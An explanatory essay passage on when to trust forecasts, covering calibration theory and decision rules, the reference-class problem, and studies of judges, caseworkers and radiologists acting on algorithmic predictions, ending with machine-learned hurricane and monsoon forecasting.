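| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Before hearing from a forecaster, you think the chance of rain is 40%. If she says 75%, you move to 70%, because you think she is a little overconfident at that level. You satisfy Total Trust about rain but not Reflection, which would require you to adopt her 75%. For example, if you learn only that her forecast is at least 75%, your probability becomes 27/36, or exactly 75%.

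If a daily bet wins £27 when it rains and loses £73 when it doesn't, it is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 73%. Alice's overconfidence matters here, because she will accept the bet at 75% when you think she should refuse. On your own, you would put the chance of rain at 40%, so you would never bet and would gain nothing. If Alice decides, she bets on 36 days, wins 27 times and loses 9, and you gain £72. You never do better by deciding alone, whatever the stakes of a bet on rain.

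You could do better still by hearing Alice's forecast and then deciding for yourself. You would bet only on the six days when she was certain, and gain £162. So it can be right to think someone a better judge than you and still adjust what she tells you. But to do this you need to know that events she gives a 75% chance happen 70% of the time. Few people know that much about a forecaster, so most decision-makers have to choose between their own opinion and the unadjusted forecast.

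Total Trust is also limited as a guide to action, because it concerns only how your opinions relate to the expert's. A devoted reader of Patrick Murphy's weather almanac could have satisfied it perfectly, since he expected Murphy to know better than he did about every day of the year. Whether deference helps you depends on the forecasts themselves. Roussos points out that people who defer to an uncalibrated expert are treating her as if she were calibrated.

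### Taking a calibrated forecast at face value

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain why calibration matters to people who act on forecasts. If a predictor is perfectly calibrated, treating each forecast as the true probability and choosing the best action for it gives an average payoff at least as high as any other rule based on the forecast alone. This is true whatever the possible actions and payoffs. Conversely, if taking the forecasts at face value is the best such rule for every possible decision, the predictor must be perfectly calibrated.

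To prove this, we can group all occasions with the same forecast, such as all days with a 45% forecast. Someone who uses only the forecast has to treat these days alike. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the event happens on 45% of these days, so each action's average payoff equals the expected payoff calculated from the forecast. The action with the highest expected payoff is therefore the best one for the group, and the same is true for every other group.

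Suppose the first showers have arrived and the farmer in Telangana has to decide whether to sow. She gains 100 if the rain continues, loses 60 if it stops, and gets 0 if she waits. If the probability that the rain continues is p, her expected gain from sowing is

100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60

This is positive when p is above 0.375, so she should sow if the chance of continued rain is more than 37.5%. A forecast of 45% implies an average gain of 12. But if the rain continues after only 30% of such forecasts, she will lose an average of 12 each time she sows, and would have done better to wait even though she followed the forecast correctly.

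Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, distinguish two guarantees, both of which the farmer has lost. "No surprises" means that people who trust the forecasts get the average payoff they expected, and "no regrets" means that no other rule based on the same forecasts would have served them better. Here she expected +12 and got −12, so the surprise is 24, and the regret is 12. Surprise can also occur without regret. If the rain continues after only 60% of the predictor's 80% forecasts, she will expect to gain 68 and actually gain 36, but she was still right to sow. A neighbour who should sow only when the chance is above 70% would lose money by following the same forecasts.

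Regret can measure how badly calibrated a predictor is. For a single kind of decision, it is the best average payoff from any rule based on the forecasts minus the average payoff from taking them at face value. If every forecast is 45% and the rain continues 30% of the time, the farmer's regret is 12. If only a quarter of the forecasts have this fault and the rest are calibrated, it is 3. Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the largest regret that any decision could produce when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The farmer's payoffs span 160, so her regret of 12 becomes 0.075 on this scale. Regret would be higher for someone with a threshold just below 45% and more to lose from a wrong choice, and the calibration decision loss when every forecast is 45% is about 0.27.

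Gopalan and Hu also show that the calibration decision loss is never more than twice a more familiar measure, the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happen. The rain model that Nizri and colleagues used in their experiment had an average gap of 9 percentage points before they corrected it, so nobody who took its forecasts at face value could lose more than 18% of the difference between their best and worst payoffs. After the correction, the limit was below 2%.

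Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that nobody can reliably measure calibration decision loss from a limited set of forecasts. If a model gives its forecasts to many decimal places, no two will be the same. Someone looking back could then fit a perfect rule to what happened, such as sowing at 45.12% and waiting at 45.13%. Even a perfectly calibrated model looks bad compared with that rule. In one of their examples, the forecasts are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, and the measured loss is at least one ninth however many forecasts there are.

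Bairaktari and colleagues recommend that decision-makers round forecasts into groups before acting on them, so that each group contains enough cases to reveal a real error. With one simple method, the number of groups should be roughly the cube root of the number of forecasts, or ten groups for 1,000 forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues prefer to limit the rules that count as alternatives, for example to those that never turn a higher forecast into a lower one. That also makes the loss measurable, but it would understate the fault in a model whose 60% forecasts came true more often than its 70% forecasts. Rounding seems better for most people, since they can do it themselves and will rarely notice the difference between 45.12% and 45%.

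### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster can be calibrated without being much use, like Bala, who gave a 50% chance of rain every week. In the sowing example, suppose the rain continues in 40% of seasons. One forecaster always says 40%, and so is calibrated. Another, also calibrated, says 70% in half of the seasons and 10% in the other half. Both have a calibration decision loss of zero, but they lead to different gains. A farmer who trusts the first will sow every year and gain an average of 4. A farmer who trusts the second will sow only in the 70% seasons, gain an average of 52 in each, and so average 26 over all seasons.

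The farmer can therefore use calibration to decide how to act on a forecast she already has, but she needs another measure to choose between forecasters. The Brier score helps, since lower is better and the first forecaster scores 0.24 while the second scores 0.15. Ideally, she would compare how much she would have earned by following each forecaster.

The theorem also compares only rules that use the forecast alone. If the farmer knows something the forecaster left out, she may do better than by following the forecast, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

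### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

Full calibration is realistic for yes-or-no questions, but much harder when there are many possible outcomes. If a model forecasts which of ten weeks the monsoon will arrive in, it gives a list of ten probabilities, and the same list may never occur twice. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, note that the data needed to calibrate such forecasts grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. They ask what people should do when they know only that a model passes some weaker test.

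Their answer is to consider every way the world could be that is consistent with the test, and choose the rule whose average payoff is best in the worst case. If the farmer knows nothing about the quality of the forecasts, she should wait, because she can't lose anything by waiting. If she knows they are fully calibrated, she should take them at face value. An intermediate case is that she knows only that forecasts between 30% and 50% are right on average as a group. Suppose they average 36%, and the rain continues after 36% of them. The cautious rule treats every forecast in the group as 36%, so she should wait even when the forecast is 45%.

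The most useful of these weaker tests is decision calibration, which checks the forecasts separately for each action they recommend. The farmer's forecasts fall into two groups, those above 37.5% and those below. If the higher group averages 60%, the rain must continue after 60% of those forecasts, and if the lower group averages 20%, after 20%. Kiyani and colleagues prove that once a predictor passes this test, the cautious rule is to act as if its forecasts were correct. Passing further tests doesn't change that rule. One predictor can also serve several decision-makers, as long as it passes the test for each of their decisions.

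Even with this guarantee, the farmer's 45% forecasts could come true only 30% of the time, if her higher forecasts came true often enough to make up for it. She would then do better to wait at 45%. But she can't learn this from the test, and any other rule could turn out worse. So the theorem justifies trust if she knows only that the forecasts passed, and it stops applying if she discovers a particular fault.

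In two small experiments, Kiyani and colleagues compared a cautious rule with taking a model's predictions at face value. They trained one model to predict demand for hired bicycles and another to predict house prices. Under normal conditions, the cautious rule earned only about 2% less for bicycles and 4% less for houses. They then altered the outcomes to do as much harm as possible to someone who took the predictions at face value, while keeping the model's partial calibration intact. Under those conditions, the cautious rule earned about 5% more for bicycles and 7% more for houses. Whether the cautious rule is worth using depends on how likely such bad conditions are, which the experiments could not show.

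### Your case and the average case

A predictor can be calibrated over a whole population and still be badly wrong about part of it. Gopalan and Hu describe a model of disease risk that is calibrated for patients in general but not for the few with a particular medical history. Those patients have no reason to trust it, and because there are few of them, the bad forecasts for them hardly affect the model's overall score.

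The same thing could happen to the farmer. Suppose a model gives every village in a region a 45% chance of continued rain, and the rain does continue in 45% of cases. But a fifth of the villages are in the hills, where it continues only 25% of the time, and the rest are on the plain, where it continues 50% of the time. Farmers who follow the forecast gain an average of 20 on the plain and lose an average of 20 in the hills. The regional average is a gain of 12, as the forecast implied, so the losses in the hills don't show up in the regional figures.

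Computer scientists have developed a stronger requirement called multicalibration, under which forecasts must be calibrated within each of many groups. Someone still has to choose the groups, and each must contain enough cases to check. Defining a group by more characteristics leaves fewer people in it. For example, there may be only one hill farmer whose land floods easily and who grows an unusual variety of rice.

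Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and it is not obvious which frequency applies. Paul Meehl's chance of dying within a year was one example. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) discusses the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. If her doctors had grouped her differently, they would have given her a different figure, which could have been just as well calibrated.

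Höltgen concludes that nobody has a true individual probability of getting cancer that doctors could discover. Every probability comes from a method that turns some facts about a case into a number and ignores the rest. This applies even to roulette. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted where the ball would land better than the usual odds allowed. Those odds, which people treat as a property of the wheel, are the best that someone can do without measuring how the wheel and ball are moving.

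If there is no true probability for this farmer's field this year, it may seem pointless to ask whether a forecast of 45% is right. Höltgen's reply is that probabilities are useful for predicting how many events in a set will happen, without telling us which ones. A set of forecasts is calibrated in this broad sense if

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = the number of the n events that happen

Suppose the farmer sows in ten seasons with forecasts that average 60%. If the forecasts are calibrated as a set, the rain will continue in six of those seasons, and she will earn 6 × 100 − 4 × 60 = 360. She can choose a rule for sowing by comparing such totals, and she doesn't need to believe that the rain had a real probability of 60% of continuing in any one season.

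Many philosophers believe in objective chances, and Höltgen's argument is unlikely to persuade all of them. But the dispute makes little difference to the farmer. When she has two calibrated forecasts, a regional one of 45% and a hill forecast of 25%, she should use the hill forecast because she will earn more by following it over the years. A forecast for a very small group is more relevant to her, but the forecaster may have too few past cases to tell whether it is calibrated.

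The reply is less comforting to someone who will face the decision only once or could not survive a bad run. A total of 360 over ten seasons does not help a farmer who loses her land after the second failed crop. Höltgen accepts that people may care about something other than the total, such as avoiding the worst outcome. A farmer with no savings could treat a loss of 60 as if it were 200, which would raise her threshold for sowing from 37.5% to about 67%. The forecast of 45% would be just as trustworthy, but it would no longer be high enough for her to sow.

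### When the world changes

Höltgen uses a standard statistical inequality to show that a badly biased predictor is unlikely to look good by luck over a long record of past forecasts. Suppose a predictor's probabilities are on average 20 percentage points too high or too low over a large population of cases. At most about one in ten samples of 200 cases would make the error look smaller than 5 points. With samples of 500 cases, at most about one in 250 would.

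But this calculation assumes that the past cases are like a random sample from a population that includes the future ones. It accounts for bad luck in the sample but not for changes in the population. If a warming climate changes what the early signs of the monsoon indicate, fifty years of good forecasts may be a poor guide to next June. The cautious rules of Kiyani and colleagues don't solve this problem either, because they protect only against changes that leave the predictor's partial calibration intact.

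No theorem can remove the risk, but the farmer can work out how large a change it would take to alter her decision. She should sow as long as the true frequency is at least 37.5%. If the forecast is 80%, it could be more than 40 points too high and she would still be right to sow. If the forecast is 45%, being 8 points too high is enough to make sowing a mistake. The same predictor can therefore be safe to rely on for one decision and unsafe for the next. She also has reason to prefer forecasters who keep scoring their recent forecasts, since they are more likely to notice when the old relationships stop holding.

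### Predictions that change the outcome

The calibration theorem assumes that people's responses to a forecast don't change the chance of the event, as is the case with rain. This assumption is often false when the forecast is about people. Computer scientists call a forecast that affects its own outcome a performative prediction, and such forecasts can make a record of accuracy misleading.

Suppose a lender charges 10% interest to applicants with a predicted default risk of 10%, and 25% interest to applicants with a predicted risk of 30%. In one group of applicants, 10% would default at the lower rate and 30% at the higher rate, because the higher repayments are harder to meet. If a model predicts a 30% risk for this group, the lender will charge 25% interest and 30% will default. If it predicts a 10% risk, the lender will charge 10% interest and 10% will default. The model is perfectly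 calibrated in both cases. The applicants are far better off with the second forecast, but comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot show that the first one harmed them. Véliz's complaint about self-fulfilling predictions applies fully to this case.

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicted. If a hospital model predicts that a patient is about to deteriorate and the nurses treat her in time, the prediction will look like a false alarm. If the hospital then retrains the model on its records, the model may learn to classify similar patients as low-risk.

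In such cases the decision-maker needs a separate forecast for each action she might take. The lender should ask how many of these applicants would default at 10% interest and how many at 25%. To check the answers, it would have to offer the cheaper loan to randomly selected applicants whom the model rates as risky, and see how many repay. This may cost money at first, but a lender that never tries it can't tell whether these borrowers would default at either rate or only because they are charged the higher one.

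The farmer can face this problem too. Her sowing has no effect on the rain, but if thousands of farmers get the same forecast and all sow the same crop, the price may fall at harvest. If her gain from a good season drops from 100 to 40, she should sow only when the chance of continued rain is above 60%. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 45% could still lead her to lose money, because the farmers' response to it has reduced the value of a good harvest.

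### What source, experience and intuition are worth

The farmer may be able to judge from a forecast's source whether anyone is likely to have checked that events given a 45% chance happen about 45% of the time, but the source alone doesn't show whether they do. A weather service that forecasts for hundreds of places every day soon collects enough outcomes to find and correct its errors, while a ministry that publishes one ten-year growth forecast does not, however distinguished its economists. The source may also suggest which way a forecast is likely to be wrong. If the seed merchant tends to say 45% when the chance is 30%, a farmer who knows this can correct for it.

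The farmer gains little by using her experience to dismiss surprising forecasts, which are the ones that could change her plans. Her experience is more useful for identifying what she knows about her own case that the forecaster has left out. If she has noticed that showers often die out early in her part of the hills, she has grounds for treating a regional forecast of 45% as closer to 25%. That adjustment changes her expected result from an average gain of 12 to an average loss of 20.

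The farmer's intuition can be tested in the same way as any other predictor, provided she writes down her probabilities. We would expect her to do well under roughly the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for trusting intuition, which are reliable signs and plenty of practice with feedback. She gets little practice with the monsoon, though, and even forty seasons with the same 45% forecast would be too few to show reliably whether the true probability was above her threshold for sowing. An institute that scores forecasts for thousands of villages can learn faster, although villages that share a monsoon provide fewer independent cases than their number suggests.

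## Do judges, doctors and caseworkers decide better with machine predictions?

In experiments, people who see a machine's prediction usually decide better than people who don't, but worse than the machine alone when the machine is the better predictor. In working courts, researchers have had trouble finding even the improvement over unaided decisions. A judge who overrides a risk score, much like a farmer who discounts a regional forecast because she knows her own hillside, acts on something the predictor has left out. But the farmer suffers from her own mistakes, while a judge's or a doctor's mistakes mostly harm other people, and a judge may never find out about them.

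### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep a large share of the low-risk ones out of jail and prison, so a low enough score came with a recommendation against locking the person up, but judges had the final say. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff, who were otherwise almost alike. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges' decisions, although they followed fewer than half of its recommendations to spare someone jail or prison.

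To test whether the scores helped, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after the scores were introduced. Judges shifted prison time from low scorers to high scorers, leaving the total unchanged. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify dangerous defendants. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

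Many of the judges' departures from the recommendations favored young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a lighter sentence, so these overrides weren't necessarily prediction errors. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for young defendants.

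Other departures from the score are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. The score was also a weak predictor. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, which limited what any judge could have gained from the score.

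### Bail and blame in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the defendant until trial, and often demands money. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. The version that took effect in March 2011 rated 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges could see the risk level but got no advice on how to use it until June of that year, when a new policy recommended that they not demand money from low- and moderate-risk defendants.

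*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, because the recommendation to judges changed while the prediction stayed the same. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom judges got no recommendation against money bail. Decisions not to demand money bail rose by about 50% for defendants who did get that recommendation. Part of the rise came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, although the score can have added almost nothing to what judges already knew about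 them.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on her own judgement takes all the blame if he commits a crime, but if she followed official advice, whoever designed the advice takes some of it. Albright infers this from judges' decisions and did not measure what they feared. Judges in Virginia did tell Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who wouldn't have. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentences, yet sentences fell after the state introduced it. Perhaps judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score.

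If this is right, a judge may rely on a score without trusting it, much as Porter's officials adopted numbers to defend themselves. Fear of blame may also discourage judges from releasing someone against official advice, since they would bear the blame alone. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites an earlier finding that the total number of releases did not rise under the Kentucky policy, and that racial gaps in release widened because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

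### Which judges should override

Judges often depart from recommendations. In Harris County, Texas, they rejected the pretrial department's advice to release a defendant as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. To tell whether such departures help, researchers need to know what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody observes.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem in a large mid-Atlantic city. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the fair comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 80 with the lowest scores, because otherwise a lenient judge would look like a bad predictor. The judge will have detained some of those 80, so outcomes for the detained defendants are missing. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and other judges released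 similar people. The researchers looked at how misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) among low-scoring defendants varied from strict judges to lenient ones, and projected the trend to a judge who released them all.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that judges overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. Mercy does little to justify these results, because the law required the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

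The other 10% beat the algorithm. As the review *Man and machine* (2026) points out, the study covered only 62 judges, so this group is about six people. These judges used the facts in the algorithm in much the same way as their colleagues, and overrode it about as often. The difference lay in private information, which a judge could learn but the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and ability to pay. The others put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and in practice they gave too much importance to an out-of-state address, which predicts very little. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the other judges also became less likely to release the unrelated defendants who came next, by up to about 12 percentage points, while the better judges showed no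 such drop.

Meehl's broken-leg cases exist, but most of these judges could not recognise them. It would also be hard to choose the good judges by their credentials. The better and worse judges had similar politics and years of experience. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

### A faulty score in Pittsburgh

Overrides look much better in a study of child welfare. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 for calls to its child-abuse hotline, based on hundreds of facts from public records. The workers who take the calls decide which families to investigate. If the model gave any child at least 18 for the risk of removal from home, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

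The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the model wrong data, often zeros in place of real entries, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done.

The workers used the tool but didn't always follow it. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it was introduced, but among cases that should have carried the high-risk flag, the share rose from 58% to 71%. They investigated 66% of the cases that the system flagged, but only 57% of those that it flagged by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around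 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

The study shows that workers took some notice of the score and kept using their own information. It doesn't prove that people can sense when a machine is wrong. A worker who never looked at the score would have produced a similar pattern, because a family whose score was too low had more worrying records than the score suggested, and the worker could read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned the job before the score existed. New staff who have always had a score might read the records less carefully.

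The results in Pittsburgh may differ from those in the bail study because the Pittsburgh model had lost facts that workers could still see, which gave them an advantage over it. The bail judges were mostly second-guessing an algorithm whose data were intact.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Doctors often don't look at a machine's prediction. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review of clinical decision-support systems which found that clinicians used them, on average, in only 34.2% of the cases where they could have. Getting doctors to look at predictions may not be enough to improve their decisions.

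Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw an AI's probabilities for possible conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five senior chest specialists. By that standard, the AI, a 2019 model trained on about 250,000 X-rays, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

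Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it shrank the gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and reduced it when the AI gave an intermediate one. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it poorly with the AI's predictions.

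The researchers attribute this to two errors. First, radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight. This error alone would have wasted some of the benefit without making anyone worse. Second, they double-counted evidence. Radiologists look at the same image as the AI, so they have already taken into account much of what it reports, but they treated its report as though it were independent.

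Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it, and correctly raises her estimate to 50%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow and some reassuring details that she missed, is 40%. If that estimate reflects everything she saw, she should lower hers to 40%. But 40% is twice the usual rate, so she may treat it as a second sign of disease. If she counts it in full as independent evidence, she will go up to 73%. If she gives it a quarter of that weight, she will go up to 56%, which is a smaller mistake but still in the wrong direction.

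Double-counting helps explain why an uncertain prediction can do harm, and it also affects when people should be involved at all. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model, that a person who combined their own information with the AI's perfectly would always add something to the AI, but a person who counts shared information twice stops being useful once the AI is good enough. If the two have mostly the same information, that happens as soon as the AI is better than the person.

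Doctors can have valuable knowledge even when a tool outperforms them. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes testing for this by comparing patients who are alike in all the data available to the model, and checking whether doctors' different decisions about them still predict the patients' outcomes. If they do, the doctors are using information that no model could learn from those data. In the paper's medical case, the screening tool was arguably more accurate than the physicians' own decisions, but the physicians still appeared to use information that was missing from the tool's data.

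### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite available evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, as when a pilot misses a fault because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, as when a doctor orders a needless biopsy because the software marked a harmless spot.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. They deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience gave some protection, but far too little.

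Radiologists trusted an AI too little in one experiment and too much in another. The two findings are compatible, because someone can give a good AI too little weight in general and still fail to notice when it is wrong. Automation may also be less to blame for "automation bias" than the name suggests. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, inaccurate advice made people less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human.

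De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the task affects whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and in cockpits, where a person could in principle check whether an answer is right, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of behaviour, where every predictor will visibly fail quite often. Time pressure and complicated tasks make automation bias worse, and having to answer for one's decisions reduces it.

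Some governments require a human to approve an algorithm's decisions as a safeguard, and this evidence casts doubt on that policy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are usually wrong about when and how to depart from an algorithm, so a human overseer can add new biases while seeming to provide protection. The Pittsburgh evidence is a reasonable counterexample, but only for workers who have the records, time and training to check the algorithm's output.

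### Together or alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

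| Kind of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The gain for creative tasks came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creating and deciding was statistically reliable. The last two rows matter more for predictions. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, the people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

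The "better of the two" is a demanding standard because it is picked after the results are in, so luck inflates its score. An employer has to choose between the staff and the software beforehand. Still, luck can't easily explain why combinations gained so much in one group of experiments and lost so much in the other.

The AI in those experiments is now old, and most of it was not generative. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers, and the review updates itself as new papers appear. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results included a measure of the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. That is too close to the earlier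 figure to show that the shortfall has grown, but better models have evidently not eliminated it. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

The new review found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. In the older review, a person nearly always received the AI's answer to the whole question and then made the final choice.

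### Remedies

A common proposal is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Some of the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did this, and the researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses. A first answer seems more useful if someone else combines it with the machine's. When the researchers used a simple statistical formula to combine the radiologists' unaided estimates with the AI's, the result was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy.

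Another proposal is to show people the machine's track record. This might help, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds signs that people give an AI more weight the more accurate they believe it to be. But the radiologists gave the AI too little weight even though they had seen figures for its performance, a comparison with other radiologists and fifty worked examples, and only 16% of those surveyed thought it inaccurate. They may have misjudged their own accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Doctors might therefore learn more from seeing their own track record than from seeing the machine's.

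Changing how the AI's answer is displayed has had mixed results. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a display that retrieves comparable cases to help doctors check the AI's answer. When the AI was right, radiologists using this display were 65% accurate, compared with 60% for those who saw only the answer and 50% for those who saw a map of the image areas that had influenced it. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with every display.

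The best-tested remedy is to let the machine decide some cases alone. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with the help of a calibrated probability from GPT-4o. When that probability was close to 0% or 100%, people would have done better to follow it. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. But when the AI put the chance at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they had useful information that its prediction didn't reflect. The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of various arrangements for combining human and AI judgments.

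| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who do see it | 75.1% |

They then tested the four arrangements that involve people, and a simplified display, on new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Nearly all the benefit came from deciding who should handle each case, and showing people the AI's probability for the cases left to them added almost nothing. The radiology data suggest the same, since most of those patients would be best served by either the radiologist or the AI, and few by a radiologist with AI assistance.

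Dividing cases between people and machines has its own risks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied a related arrangement, in which the AI withholds its prediction when it is unsure. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but people missed more of the cases they were looking for. In cancer screening, those missed cases could outweigh the benefit. A court that divided its cases would also have to accept that no judge had decided some of them.

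The best division of work between people and AI also changes as the models improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best division would still leave a fair number of statements to people, but it would be hardly more accurate than the AI alone. However, fact-checkers have little private information about a Wikipedia statement, whereas a judge who asks a defendant about his drug treatment can learn something that isn't in any database.

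## How did hurricane forecasters and farmers come to rely on machine-learned weather forecasts?

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami was able to check machine-learned weather models before relying on them. Its forecasters learn within days whether a storm went where they predicted, and the center scores both its own forecasts and those of the computer models its staff consult. The 38 million Indian farmers who received a machine-learned monsoon forecast by text message in 2025 had no such scores to look at, so they had to judge it by the name of the ministry that sent it and their memories of past seasons.

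### Learning from past weather

Physics-based and learned models both start with a description of the current atmosphere. A physics-based model then solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move, which takes a supercomputer hours. A learned model applies patterns found in decades of past weather. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, part of a family called WeatherNext, learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so Google can run it many times for each storm (50 in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026) to get a range of possible tracks and wind speeds.

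Nobody can fully explain why Google DeepMind's hurricane model is so accurate. It divides the world into squares 28 kilometres across, although meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required fine detail of its core. The company calls the model's success at that resolution an open research question. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), several specialists describe their unease. "It makes us a little uncomfortable," said Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, because meteorologists like to know why an answer is right.

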